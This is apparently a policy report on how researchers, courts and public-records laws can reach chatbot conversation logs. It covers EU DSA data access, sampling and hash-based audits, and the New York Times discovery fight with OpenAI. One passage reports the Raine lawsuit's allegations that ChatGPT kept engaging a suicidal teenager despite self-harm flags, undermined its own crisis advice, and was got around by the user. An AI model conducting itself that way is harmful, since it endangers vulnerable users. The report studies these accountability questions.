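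Genetic archives also contain information about people other than the donor, since a genome reveals something about the donor's siblings. But chats can name those people and describe private events such as a recent argument, so an archive of chats would need heavier masking. It would still have the selection bias of any collection that relies on volunteers.

The designs work better together. A query could show that eviction questions had doubled, and a researcher could then read a few hundred of them in a secure room to check the labels and see what the chatbot said.

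### One request from start to finish

Suppose Ines, who teaches housing law at a university, wants to know how often ChatGPT gives tenants the wrong notice period. She counts a reply as wrong if it states a period that did not apply in the user's region when the conversation took place. She therefore needs the region, the date and the whole conversation, but not the user's age, email address or other chats.

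A panel independent of the provider examines her plan. The hardest question the panel asks will probably be why she doesn't test the chatbot with invented tenants instead. She can answer that invented tenants won't show how many real tenants ask, or how often they forget to mention the date on the letter. The panel approves the project on condition that only she and a second lawyer read the chats, and that they finish within three months.

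The provider then draws two million conversations at random, and its software flags 4,000 of them as questions about eviction. Ines takes a random sample of 500. She also has to find out how many eviction questions the software missed. When a random sample of *n* conversations contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. If she reads a random 1,000 of the 1,996,000 unflagged conversations and finds no eviction questions, the rate could still be three in 1,000, or about 6,000 missed conversations, more than the software found. To show that it had missed no more than 400, she would have to check about 15,000 without finding any. A second program with looser rules could pick out the unflagged conversations most worth reading.

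Software masks names and addresses before Ines sees the chats, and she reports anything it missed. She and her colleague log in under their own names, and the server records which chats they open. They judge each reply independently and then discuss their disagreements. They find 15 wrong answers among the 500.

Someone outside the team checks everything before it leaves the server. A table by region might show a single wrong answer in Maria's region, given to a pregnant tenant. The checker removes that row and a second one, because readers could otherwise work out the missing number by subtracting the visible rows from the total of 15. Quotations are harder to check because a minimum group size can't be applied to a sentence, so Ines describes the typical mistakes in her own words instead of quoting them.

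The provider gets 30 days to point out factual errors and trade secrets in Ines's draft, but it can't block publication. Ines publishes the error rate with its margin of error, her definition of an error, and the number of conversations the provider couldn't supply. If Maria's chat was in the sample, two people have read a masked copy of it.

### Access that depends on goodwill

Unless a law compels it, a provider can refuse Ines's request or grant it only once. The Center for Humane Technology describes existing partnerships between researchers and AI companies as one-off and time-limited. It adds that a company may hesitate to open its data if its competitors don't. Even in Anthropic's trial with outside groups, the Oxford team couldn't read the chats to check whether the company was right to withhold its results.

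Researchers who rely on a company's goodwill can lose access to data quickly, as those who study social media have found. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) describes how X ended free access to its data in February 2023, halting many projects and shutting down research tools such as Botometer, which detected automated accounts. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts, in August 2024, though it had launched a replacement. Reddit set up a programme for researchers, but it approved only about a third of applications, and its staff reviewed papers before publication. If a chatbot company could review Ines's paper in this way, she might leave out an unflattering result without being told to.

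The need for funding makes the dependence worse. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win a grant, but need the grant to pay for the time and legal help it takes to apply for data. Young researchers and those at poorer institutions are the most likely to give up.

### A legal right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to give researchers access to data, rather than leaving it to the companies' goodwill. This duty is among the Act's strictest rules, which apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Under Article 40, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces in full, researchers apply to the company for data that anyone can see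 on the service, and to a national regulator for internal data, which the regulator can order the company to provide.

Ines would need the route to internal data. To become a "vetted researcher", she has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose her funding. She must also show that she needs the data she asks for and can keep it secure, and promise to publish her results free of charge. She doesn't have to be based in the EU, but a journalist with no link to a research organisation couldn't apply.

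The research must also help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or judge what the company is doing about them. These risks include illegal content, harm to children or to mental health, and effects on elections and fundamental rights. A study of chatbots that discourage teenagers from talking to their families would easily qualify. Ines would have to argue that bad advice on evictions is a systemic risk and not just a series of individual mistakes.

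The regulator in the country where the company is established decides on applications for access. For ChatGPT, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. On its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it encourages researchers in other EU countries to apply through their own national regulator, which does an initial assessment and passes the application on.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. The regulator chooses how the researcher will get the data, and can require a secure server where researchers have individual logins, can see only the data in the request and have their activity recorded. The company must supply documents that explain the data, and can't restrict the researchers' use of standard analytical tools unless the regulator has agreed.

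The company can ask for changes only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that providing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. In either case it has to propose an alternative. Commercial interests alone don't justify a refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions. The regulator has to consider users' privacy when it sets the conditions, so privacy isn't a separate ground for objection. The law itself gives the company a legal basis for sharing personal data, including health data. The company therefore doesn't need users' consent, and Maria might never learn that Ines had read her chat.

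| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides whether to send the company a request | 80 working days, with extensions in justified cases |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation, if it disagrees | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

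The company pays for mediation, which the regulator can decline. If every stage took its full time, the procedure would last nearly eight months, even without an extension. By then, OpenAI would normally have erased the chats that users deleted in the first six months. This is too slow for researchers who want to study a chatbot failure from the previous week.

### Whether the law covers ChatGPT conversations

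ChatGPT became the first chatbot to face these rules when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Until then, no regulator can use Article 40 to make the company hand over conversations to researchers.

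The label "search engine" may not cover every ChatGPT conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users there. Maria's conversation about her tenancy rights seems to fall within the designation if ChatGPT searched the web, but this is less clear if it answered from what the model had learned in training, even though she may not have noticed any difference.

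Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reported that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can examine the functions behind it and "related systems, where applicable". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system, whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. That would be the sensible reading, since a rule that protected users only when the chatbot searched the web would be hard to justify. But a company that wanted to resist a request could argue that the chat function is not a related system.

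It could also argue about the word "data", which neither Article 40 nor the Commission's regulation defines. The regulation's examples include users' profiles, the content they have seen, their comments and the results of product tests, but not conversations with a chatbot, though the list isn't meant to be exhaustive. Still, according to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms tend to interpret the word narrowly, as aggregated and anonymised sets of numbers. Under that interpretation, Ines would get a table of topics and no conversations.

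No request for a chatbot's conversation logs appears to have become public. The closest is from AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning and research organisation, which applied for internal Google data in October 2025, the week the new rules took effect. It wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's results. Answering this would require traffic figures, which are much less sensitive than conversations.

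The route to public data gives researchers few ChatGPT conversations, because chats aren't visible unless users share them. It is more useful for Grok, whose replies on X are public posts on a designated platform. Researchers' clearest right of access therefore currently covers chatbot conversations that are already public.

### How platforms have treated researchers

The rules on public data have applied since 2023, but X accepted only 4.7 per cent of researchers' requests, according to Commission findings reported in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for this. The access X did offer researchers was equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

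X had also rejected people who couldn't prove that the data would serve only research on systemic risks. The Commission considered this requirement too narrow and treated a wait of more than two months as an unlawful delay, according to the article *Digital Services Act* on the German news site netzpolitik.org. A provider could easily reject Ines on the same grounds, since her data on evictions would also be useful for ordinary legal research.

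Courts can help researchers get data if the researchers sue quickly. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a group that studies elections, free access to public data before the Hungarian election. The group had lost an earlier case about a German election because it waited too long to sue. The 2026 ruling also confirmed that researchers can sue in their own country, which spares a German team the cost of going to court in Ireland.

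In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's promises to improve, which include free access and a faster application process. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, was cautious because the Commission had disclosed few details and a project tracking researchers' applications had not recorded any case in which X granted direct access. Some applicants had received repeated sets of standard questions.

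Access doesn't guarantee good data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reviews technical studies of the interfaces that platforms provide for researchers, and concludes that the data differs from what ordinary users see. The companies decide which kinds of post, account and historical record to include. Researchers can find gaps in data on public posts by looking at the website, but nobody outside OpenAI could check data on private chats this way.

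The route to internal data is newer and has produced even less. According to the European Commission, regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a conference talk that September in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said regulators had approved no applications. Weller also said the catalogues in which platforms are supposed to list their internal data are superficial, so researchers have to guess what to ask for. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a note from earlier in 2026 by the law firm Matheson, mentions a report that the Irish regulator had rejected one application.

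Some of this delay comes from reasonable caution. Regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants, and Maria would want them to. But the first request for chatbot logs will probably take longer than the first request for social media data, because it will raise all the same questions and several new ones about private text.

### What authorities can see

Article 40 also lets regulators themselves demand the data they need to check whether a company is obeying the DSA, and make the company explain how its algorithms work. They can use the data only to check compliance, so the public would hear about the results of an investigation without seeing the logs.

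Designated companies must also assess their risks and pay for an independent audit every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that the risks Google lists now include unhealthy relationships with chatbots and people's use of AI when thinking about suicide. One auditor rejected Pornhub's argument against checking users' ages and rated the company non-compliant for the second year running. But these audits compare a company's conduct with its legal duties, so an auditor could approve OpenAI's procedure for handling bad legal advice without reading any of the advice. Scott and Jahangir stress that the audits don't establish whether users are safe.

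The EU's AI Act requires logs for some AI systems but gives researchers, journalists and users no right to read them. The rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The maker must design the system to record events automatically, and must keep any logs under its control for at least six months. An authority can demand to see the logs if it gives reasons, but must keep them confidential.

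An ordinary chat about an eviction would not usually count as high-risk. Even where the duty applies, the log records events relevant to safety and monitoring, and it need not contain everything the user and the system wrote. The Act therefore helps an authority find out why a recruitment tool rejected someone, but it doesn't create an archive of conversations.

American researchers have no equivalent of Article 40 for chatbots. A US government agency argued that outsiders need different kinds of access for different questions, and that someone looking for unlawful discrimination might need only a system's inputs and outputs (NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024)). It also warned that researchers could be sued for breaking a company's terms of service. The Senate's bill on access to social media data might not cover chatbots, and the bills on auditing chatbots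 don't specify whether auditors would read real conversations. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish these counts, but the law gives nobody access to the logs.

### Checking that nothing is missing

Even with a right to the data, Ines can't tell whether OpenAI has left out a bad week if the company draws the two million conversations itself. Victor Alamercery, who represented the Commission at the Paris meeting, acknowledged that researchers will have to check platforms' data against other sources. Donated chats would be a good source, because every conversation a donor has kept should also appear in the provider's records.

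It is safer for the auditor to draw the sample. The provider numbers all of a month's conversations and states the total. The auditor then picks numbers at random, using a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery. But the provider still holds the logs, so it could edit or replace an embarrassing conversation after seeing that the auditor has picked it.

A cryptographic commitment would expose this. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, the smallest change produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that matches. The provider and the auditor would go through these steps:

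1. The provider computes a hash for each conversation, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one code is left.
2. It publishes this final code and the number of conversations.
3. The auditor draws random numbers, and the provider hands over those conversations.
4. For each conversation, the provider also supplies the hashes that were paired with it on the way up. The auditor recomputes the final code and checks that it matches the published one.

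The structure is called a Merkle tree, and checking it takes little computation. A billion conversations need 30 rounds of pairing, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The proof for one conversation is therefore 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, less than a kilobyte in total. If the provider had altered one conversation in 100 since publishing the code, checking a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered conversation.

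The provider should add a secret random number to each conversation before hashing it. Otherwise, an auditor who received the hash of a short chat as part of a proof could test guesses about what it said. When a user deletes a chat, the provider can erase both the text and the secret number, so that nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses. But a dishonest provider could hide bad conversations by pretending that users deleted them, so the auditor should look for sudden jumps in deletions.

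Masking also stops the copy that Ines reads from matching the hash of the original. The provider could solve this by hashing each small piece of a conversation separately. It could then replace the landlord's name with its hash and still prove that the rest of the text was unchanged.

A commitment can't reveal what the provider left out before it computed the code. Users could help detect omissions if the chatbot gave them a receipt for each conversation, which their own software could later check against the published code. Suppose the provider had dropped one conversation in 1,000, and 5,000 users each checked one at random. The chance that at least one would find a conversation missing is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. If it had dropped only one in a million, the chance would be 0.5 per cent. A provider that hid only its worst conversations would therefore probably go undetected, unless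 the people in those conversations checked.

Auditors can also hold conversations from test accounts and then look for those conversations in the log, though the provider might recognise the accounts. Stationing auditors inside the company would be more thorough, because they could inspect the system that writes the logs. One group that responded to the American agency's consultation cited a banking precedent, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York keeps a team inside every major bank in the city. The group wanted auditors to examine AI models, but the same arrangement would suit logs.

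Web browsers rely on public logs built as Merkle trees to expose false security certificates for websites, so the method works at a very large scale. No chatbot provider appears to have published such commitments for its conversation logs. A provider could publish them without revealing any chats, but it would have to start before an auditor asked for the data, because a commitment can't prove what the records contained before it was published.

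## Disclosure forced by courts and public-records laws

American courts can order a company to give its opponents evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the case, without the consent of the people whose words the evidence contains. This process is called discovery. By September 2026, lawyers in New York representing The New York Times and other publishers that are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement had been working on 20 million ChatGPT conversations for months, while European regulators had not approved any researcher's application for platforms' internal data. Public-records laws can also force disclosure when the person using the chatbot works for the government.

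### How the publishers got 20 million conversations

The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and several other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users, whether from its training or from web pages it had just fetched, and only the logs could show that. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, and in July they asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million. In a later brief, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old conversations for storage and has to decompress each one before searching its text.

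The publishers accepted 20 million conversations but reserved the right to ask for more. In August they chose the conversations from an OpenAI list that gave details about each chat but not its text. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a note on the dispute by the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI then spent months unpacking the conversations and removing identifying details.

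In October the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI would hand over. The publishers expected all of it. OpenAI said it had never agreed to that, and offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations connected with the publishers' work. It would look for keywords and matching runs of consecutive words, and use software to label what people were doing in the other chats. The publishers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations were relevant in this narrow sense, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI's offer would therefore have kept nearly all of the sample private.

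In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the evidence in the case, required OpenAI to produce everything. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why users would not be adequately protected by its removal of identifying details and the court's protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and how they may use it. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken an agreement. Wang also cited a California case in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered that sample.

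On 3 December Wang refused to reconsider. She reasoned that conversations that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence. OpenAI argues that its copying was "fair use", which American copyright law permits. Part of its argument is that people mostly use ChatGPT for things that have nothing to do with the publishers, which makes users' ordinary conversations evidence. Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the same 20 million conversations to a group of authors who were suing it.

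District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. *When Chats Become Evidence*, an analysis in the National Law Review (2026), lists the three safeguards that satisfied him: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. He also found no legal authority requiring courts to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

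### How much the three safeguards protect

Reducing the number of conversations disclosed protects frequent users less than it seems to. Suppose OpenAI held 20 billion conversations and the publishers chose at random. Each conversation would have a one in 1,000 chance of selection, but someone with 500 conversations would have a 39 per cent chance of having at least one in the sample (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The lawyers could search for that conversation, though they would probably never read it.

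OpenAI objected mainly to the second safeguard, because removing identifiers leaves private matters such as medical details, business plans or questions about immigration status in the text. It added that Wang had refused to make The Times hand over its own staff's conversations with an AI tool, which the newspaper wanted to protect partly because of its reporters' confidential work. OpenAI thought it backwards to protect a party to the lawsuit better than strangers who had no chance to object. This argument has some merit, although journalists have a recognised legal claim to protect their sources and most ChatGPT users have no similar claim.

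OpenAI also relied on a 2010 appeal about wiretaps, in which the court had stopped a judge from giving a financial regulator thousands of recorded calls without first limiting them to relevant ones. Stein thought the comparison failed because investigators had recorded those calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI had kept them lawfully. But Maria's choice to tell a chatbot about her landlord was not a choice to tell a newspaper's lawyers, and it is weak evidence of who else she expected to read her words.

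The protective order is the strongest of the three, because it keeps the conversations out of public view and a court can punish anyone who breaks it. But as OpenAI pointed out, it can't undo the first disclosure. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had asked or notified the users. The article mistook 20 million conversations for 20 million users, but its complaint doesn't depend on the number. Notifying people would have been awkward, because OpenAI would have had to keep a link between each cleaned conversation and an account. OpenAI could at least have let users opt out before anyone drew the sample, though this would have introduced some selection bias.

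### Redacted, replaced and deleted logs

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, and the publishers found that it had many gaps. At a hearing on 15 January 2026, Wang called the volume of redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo them quickly and redact less, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*. The publishers put the number of redactions at more than 19 billion. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation, more than the number of words in many short chats.

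According to the publishers' motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI answered that it had used an AI redaction tool and "augmented" it. The company had called its redactions "intentionally robust". Whatever its motive, a party that redacts evidence against itself has little reason to redact sparingly, and it can describe any excessive redaction as protecting its users. OpenAI delivered a new version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that OpenAI still masked some of their names and web addresses in that version.

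Masking names could matter a great deal in this case, because the publishers were looking for copies of news articles, which are full of names. If software replaces every name in a conversation with a label, each label interrupts the run of identical words, so a search for long runs may miss a copied article. The same masking would hardly affect a researcher studying flattery.

In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, so a chat that a user had deleted might survive because of a lawsuit the user had nothing to do with. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs anyway, including some they had already chosen for the sample, and replaced them with others.

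According to their motion, over a million conversations were replaced because of deletions and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". The motion rounds the total up to a tenth of the sample, or more than two million, but the two figures suggest nearer 9 per cent if the first is only slightly over a million. The publishers' expert believes that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web, which are the most likely to draw on recent news.

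The publishers also count the billions of conversations that users had deleted or held in temporary mode as lost evidence. Those users would presumably say that OpenAI had only kept its promise. A company can't both erase a chat when the user asks and save it in case somebody sues, so a court that orders preservation is overriding the user's choice. The court should therefore specify early and precisely which chats the company must keep. The publishers could have used a random sample of deleted chats to check whether these differed from the rest, without OpenAI having to keep them all.

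### A further 88 million conversations

In February 2026 the publishers and OpenAI began arguing over two older collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. According to the publishers, OpenAI had assembled the larger one and removed personal details from it by June 2023, months before The Times sued. OpenAI called the collections incomplete, unrepresentative and useless to the case.

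On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce both. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the conversations date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles. This makes them useful for finding instances of copying, but a poor guide to how often ChatGPT copied after the filter was added. Wang told the two sides to agree on how to protect users, in light of her rulings on the first sample.

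In May OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been available to them since April 2025, on a computer set up for inspecting training data. The publishers replied that this made no sense, since the company had spent months arguing that handing them over would violate users' privacy. Either the publishers had been able to open tens of millions of chats for a year, in what was supposed to be a tightly controlled setting, without either side noticing, or the chats had stayed closed and OpenAI had misdescribed its own production. In both cases, it seems that nobody had a reliable record of who could see what.

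### What the judge has found and what the publishers allege

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations as evidence, though the publishers would still use them to show how ChatGPT works. They also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" copying, to tell the jury so, and to make OpenAI pay some of their costs.

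The publishers' central accusation is that OpenAI lied about its ability to search its logs. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer swore that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content and would have to build one. The publishers say the same engineer's testimony in April 2026 showed that OpenAI had built such tools years earlier, for an internal project on how often its models repeated text. Most of that testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders can't judge whether the tools could have done what the publishers wanted.

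| Claim about OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|
| It redacted the first version of the sample far too heavily | Wang said so at the January hearing and ordered a new version |
| Its witness was badly prepared, and its lawyers' objections obstructed the questioning | Wang found this in her March order |
| It broke the order to preserve logs | Alleged; in February Wang called compliance "an ongoing issue" |
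| It misled the court about its ability to search | Alleged |
| Its replacements skewed the sample | Alleged, on the basis of the publishers' expert |

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), which follows these lawsuits, quotes Wang's March finding that the objections and the witness's answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination of OpenAI". Wang put off deciding on sanctions.

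OpenAI's spokesman called the accusations "blatantly false" and said that the publishers were trying to invade the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In August OpenAI told the court that it had not violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search, as Moreno (2026) reported for Law360. It added that it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history, and that the publishers wanted to avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

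No decision on the motion appears to have become public by early December 2026. The court has not decided the main issue either. In early November, both sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could settle the fair-use question without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

### What the 20 million conversations showed

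OpenAI's expert searched the sample and found 24 cases in which ChatGPT had repeated the publishers' text word for word, or about one in every 830,000 conversations (0.00012 per cent). The count comes from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), as reported by PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, such as 0.00011 per cent for The Times and the Daily News group.

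With only 24 cases, the margin of error is about 40 per cent either way. The disputed replacements add some doubt, but probably not much. At the average rate, the 1.7 million missing conversations would contain two cases of copying. Even at ten times that rate, the total would be a little over 40, or one conversation in about 460,000. The masked names are a bigger worry, because they could have hidden copies anywhere in the sample. The count also leaves out answers that paraphrased an article closely enough to save someone from reading it, which are a large part of the publishers' complaint.

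Even at this low rate, ChatGPT would have repeated the publishers' text about 24,000 times in 20 billion conversations. Whether that is a lot depends on the legal question, but both sides now have an estimate to argue about.

OpenAI benefited from the disclosure it had fought. Few people would have believed its figure of 24 cases if it had run the search alone. The figure is more credible because OpenAI's opponents, who had every reason to find more copying, searched the same conversations. They needed access to the sample to do this, but it's much less clear that they needed a copy of every conversation in it.

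### Who should draw the sample and mask it

The *National Law Review* article notes that an offer to run the search and hand over the results also shifts control. The side that owns the search tool decides what counts as a match, and the other side can't check what the search missed. OpenAI's October proposal had this weakness. The court responded by giving the publishers everything, but OpenAI still retrieved the conversations, chose the replacements and did the masking. OpenAI therefore kept control over the quality of the data, and the users, who had the most to lose from bad masking, had no say at either stage.

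It would have been better to use a special master, a neutral expert whom American judges can appoint to handle technical disputes. The expert could have copied the chosen conversations on the day the publishers submitted their list, so that later deletions made no difference. The expert could also have published a count of the conversations that OpenAI could not retrieve and drawn their replacements at random.

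The expert could have first masked 100 conversations and shown them to both sides. This trial would have revealed in an afternoon that the masking made conversations unreadable, before anyone processed 20 million of them. It could also have shown whether the masking removed too little.

The expert could then have run both sides' searches on the original text, inside a closed system, and released only the matches and a random sample of the rest. With the upper estimate of 1,200 relevant conversations and a random sample of 10,000, the lawyers would have received about 11,200 conversations instead of 20 million. The sample would have been large enough to estimate how people use ChatGPT to within one percentage point, which is about the precision needed for the fair-use argument.

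This plan also has a weakness, because 10,000 random conversations would be unlikely to reveal that the searches had missed some kinds of copying. Even if none of them contained a missed case, up to about 6,000 such cases could remain in the full sample, by the same three-in-*n* rule that applied to Ines's eviction questions. The publishers would therefore need the right to revise their searches and run them again. This would add time, but the plan would still take hardly longer than the route the court took.

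The same division of labour would suit research and audits. Having an auditor draw the sample isn't enough if the provider can still replace conversations and decide how much of the text its critics may read.

### One family's access to a chatbot's record

A protective order has kept the publishers' 20 million conversations from public view, and the public has learned little from them beyond a few percentages. It has learned far more about how a chatbot can behave from a single user's conversations. After Adam Raine died in April 2025, his parents looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of exchanges with ChatGPT, which they could read without a court order, a researcher's licence or OpenAI's permission.

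In August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. Their complaint quotes at length the conversations in which he came to rely on the chatbot. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing interrupted the conversations. A monthly total of such flags would not have shown an outsider that so many concerned one person, or what the chatbot replied.

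On the day the parents sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later. Adam's father testified to a Senate committee that September. The complaint would probably have had less effect if it had only described the chatbot's conduct in general terms, because OpenAI could have dismissed a description as a misunderstanding much more easily than the chatbot's actual words.

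But a complaint is one side's account. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that the family had quoted selectively. OpenAI gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them. Sealing them was right, because they are so private and some passages could harm other vulnerable readers. But it leaves the public with the family's selection and OpenAI's summary, and no way to decide between them. Both could be accurate, since a chatbot may recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still undermine that advice in the messages in between.

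A lawsuit is better than a newspaper story at testing such claims because a judge or jury can read the whole record and hear experts on both sides. But lawsuits are slow, and most settle before anyone rules on the facts. The family may also have to disclose much about its own life. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI's lawyers asked the Raines for a list of the people who had attended their son's memorial.

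Disclosure through lawsuits depends on chance. Adam Raine's parents could get into his phone, his chats were still there, and they were willing to let strangers read some of them. If he had used temporary chats, they might have found nothing. Other families may never find out that a chatbot was involved, or may prefer to grieve in private. The cases that reach court therefore can't show how often such things happen, but one case was enough to show that suicidal conversations should be counted. OpenAI published its first estimates of them two months after the Raines sued.

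### Officials' chats as public records

Publishers and bereaved families have to allege harm before a court will help them, but under a freedom-of-information law, anyone can ask for official records without giving a reason and publish what they get.

In March 2025 New Scientist magazine obtained some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum", "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department had refused an earlier request for his entire history because it mixed personal and official use, but then granted a narrower request covering only official use.

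Kyle was responsible for the government's policy on AI, and the conversations showed the public what an AI company's product had told him about it. ChatGPT's answer to his question about small businesses included worries about regulation and a lack of government support. If a lobbyist had given him that answer in a meeting, the public would have a clear interest in knowing about it. Nothing in the conversations was scandalous, and looking up unfamiliar words is a normal part of a minister's work.

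In August 2025 the local broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX reported on thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs they had obtained from the cities of Everett and Bellingham in Washington State. Staff had used the chatbot to draft policy documents, replies to residents, and letters for their mayors to sign. One letter supported a Native American nation's application for a state grant. Most people who received these messages had no way of knowing that a chatbot had written them.

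In a more serious case, a later batch of records from Bellingham showed that an employee had asked ChatGPT to write requirements for a city contract that would exclude one company and favour another. The finished contract documents would have looked ordinary, and the intention behind them was visible only in the log. Someone had to read the conversation to discover it, because neither counting topics nor testing the chatbot would have exposed it.

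New Scientist later found that thousands of British civil servants, including some who assist the prime minister, were using a government chatbot called Redbox. Officials refused to say on the record exactly how civil servants used it.

Officials have a weaker claim to privacy in these conversations than Maria has in hers. Her conversation affects mainly herself and her family, but officials exercise power on other people's behalf, and the public needs to see how they do it. A planning officer's conversation, for example, may determine whether Maria's building gets a permit. Officials also know, or should know, that the law treats their working papers as records, so disclosure doesn't break any promise made to them.

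That reasoning applies only to the official's work. If a housing officer pastes Maria's email, which mentions her pregnancy, into ChatGPT and asks for a polite refusal, the officer has little right to keep the exchange secret, but Maria is still entitled to keep her pregnancy out of the newspapers. British law exempts personal information if releasing it would be unfair to the person concerned. Washington's law counts a disclosure as an invasion of privacy only if it would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and is not of legitimate concern to the public. Disclosing Maria's health information would meet both conditions, though disclosing the officer's clumsy first draft would probably not meet either.

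Other exemptions protect the work of government. British departments can withhold information about policy that is still taking shape, or information whose release would discourage frank advice, unless the public interest in releasing it is greater. The concern about frank advice can apply only to the official's half of a chatbot conversation, because a chatbot, unlike a human adviser, won't speak less freely if the press might print its advice. Washington State lets agencies withhold drafts and opinions while they are making a decision, but generally not after they have acted on it. Both systems also protect legal advice, though whether that includes advice from a chatbot is a separate question. A British department can also refuse a request that would take more than about 24 hours of staff time, which is an obstacle when someone has to read hundreds of long chats to remove residents' names.

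Officials also often have to separate their own work records from their private ones. In 2015 Washington's Supreme Court held that a prosecutor's work messages on a private phone could be public records. It let employees search their own phones if they swore to the result. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a personal ChatGPT account. An employee who had tried to rig a contract would then be the first to decide whether the conversation about it counted as work, which is a smaller version of the problem the publishers had with OpenAI.

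Public bodies can avoid most of it if they give staff a work account, keep its logs themselves and tell staff to use only that account for official business. When a request arrived, a records officer could then search the logs instead of the person who typed the questions. The account should have no temporary mode, because conversations held in it could disappear before anyone knew to ask for them.

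## How being read changes behaviour, and the case for confidentiality

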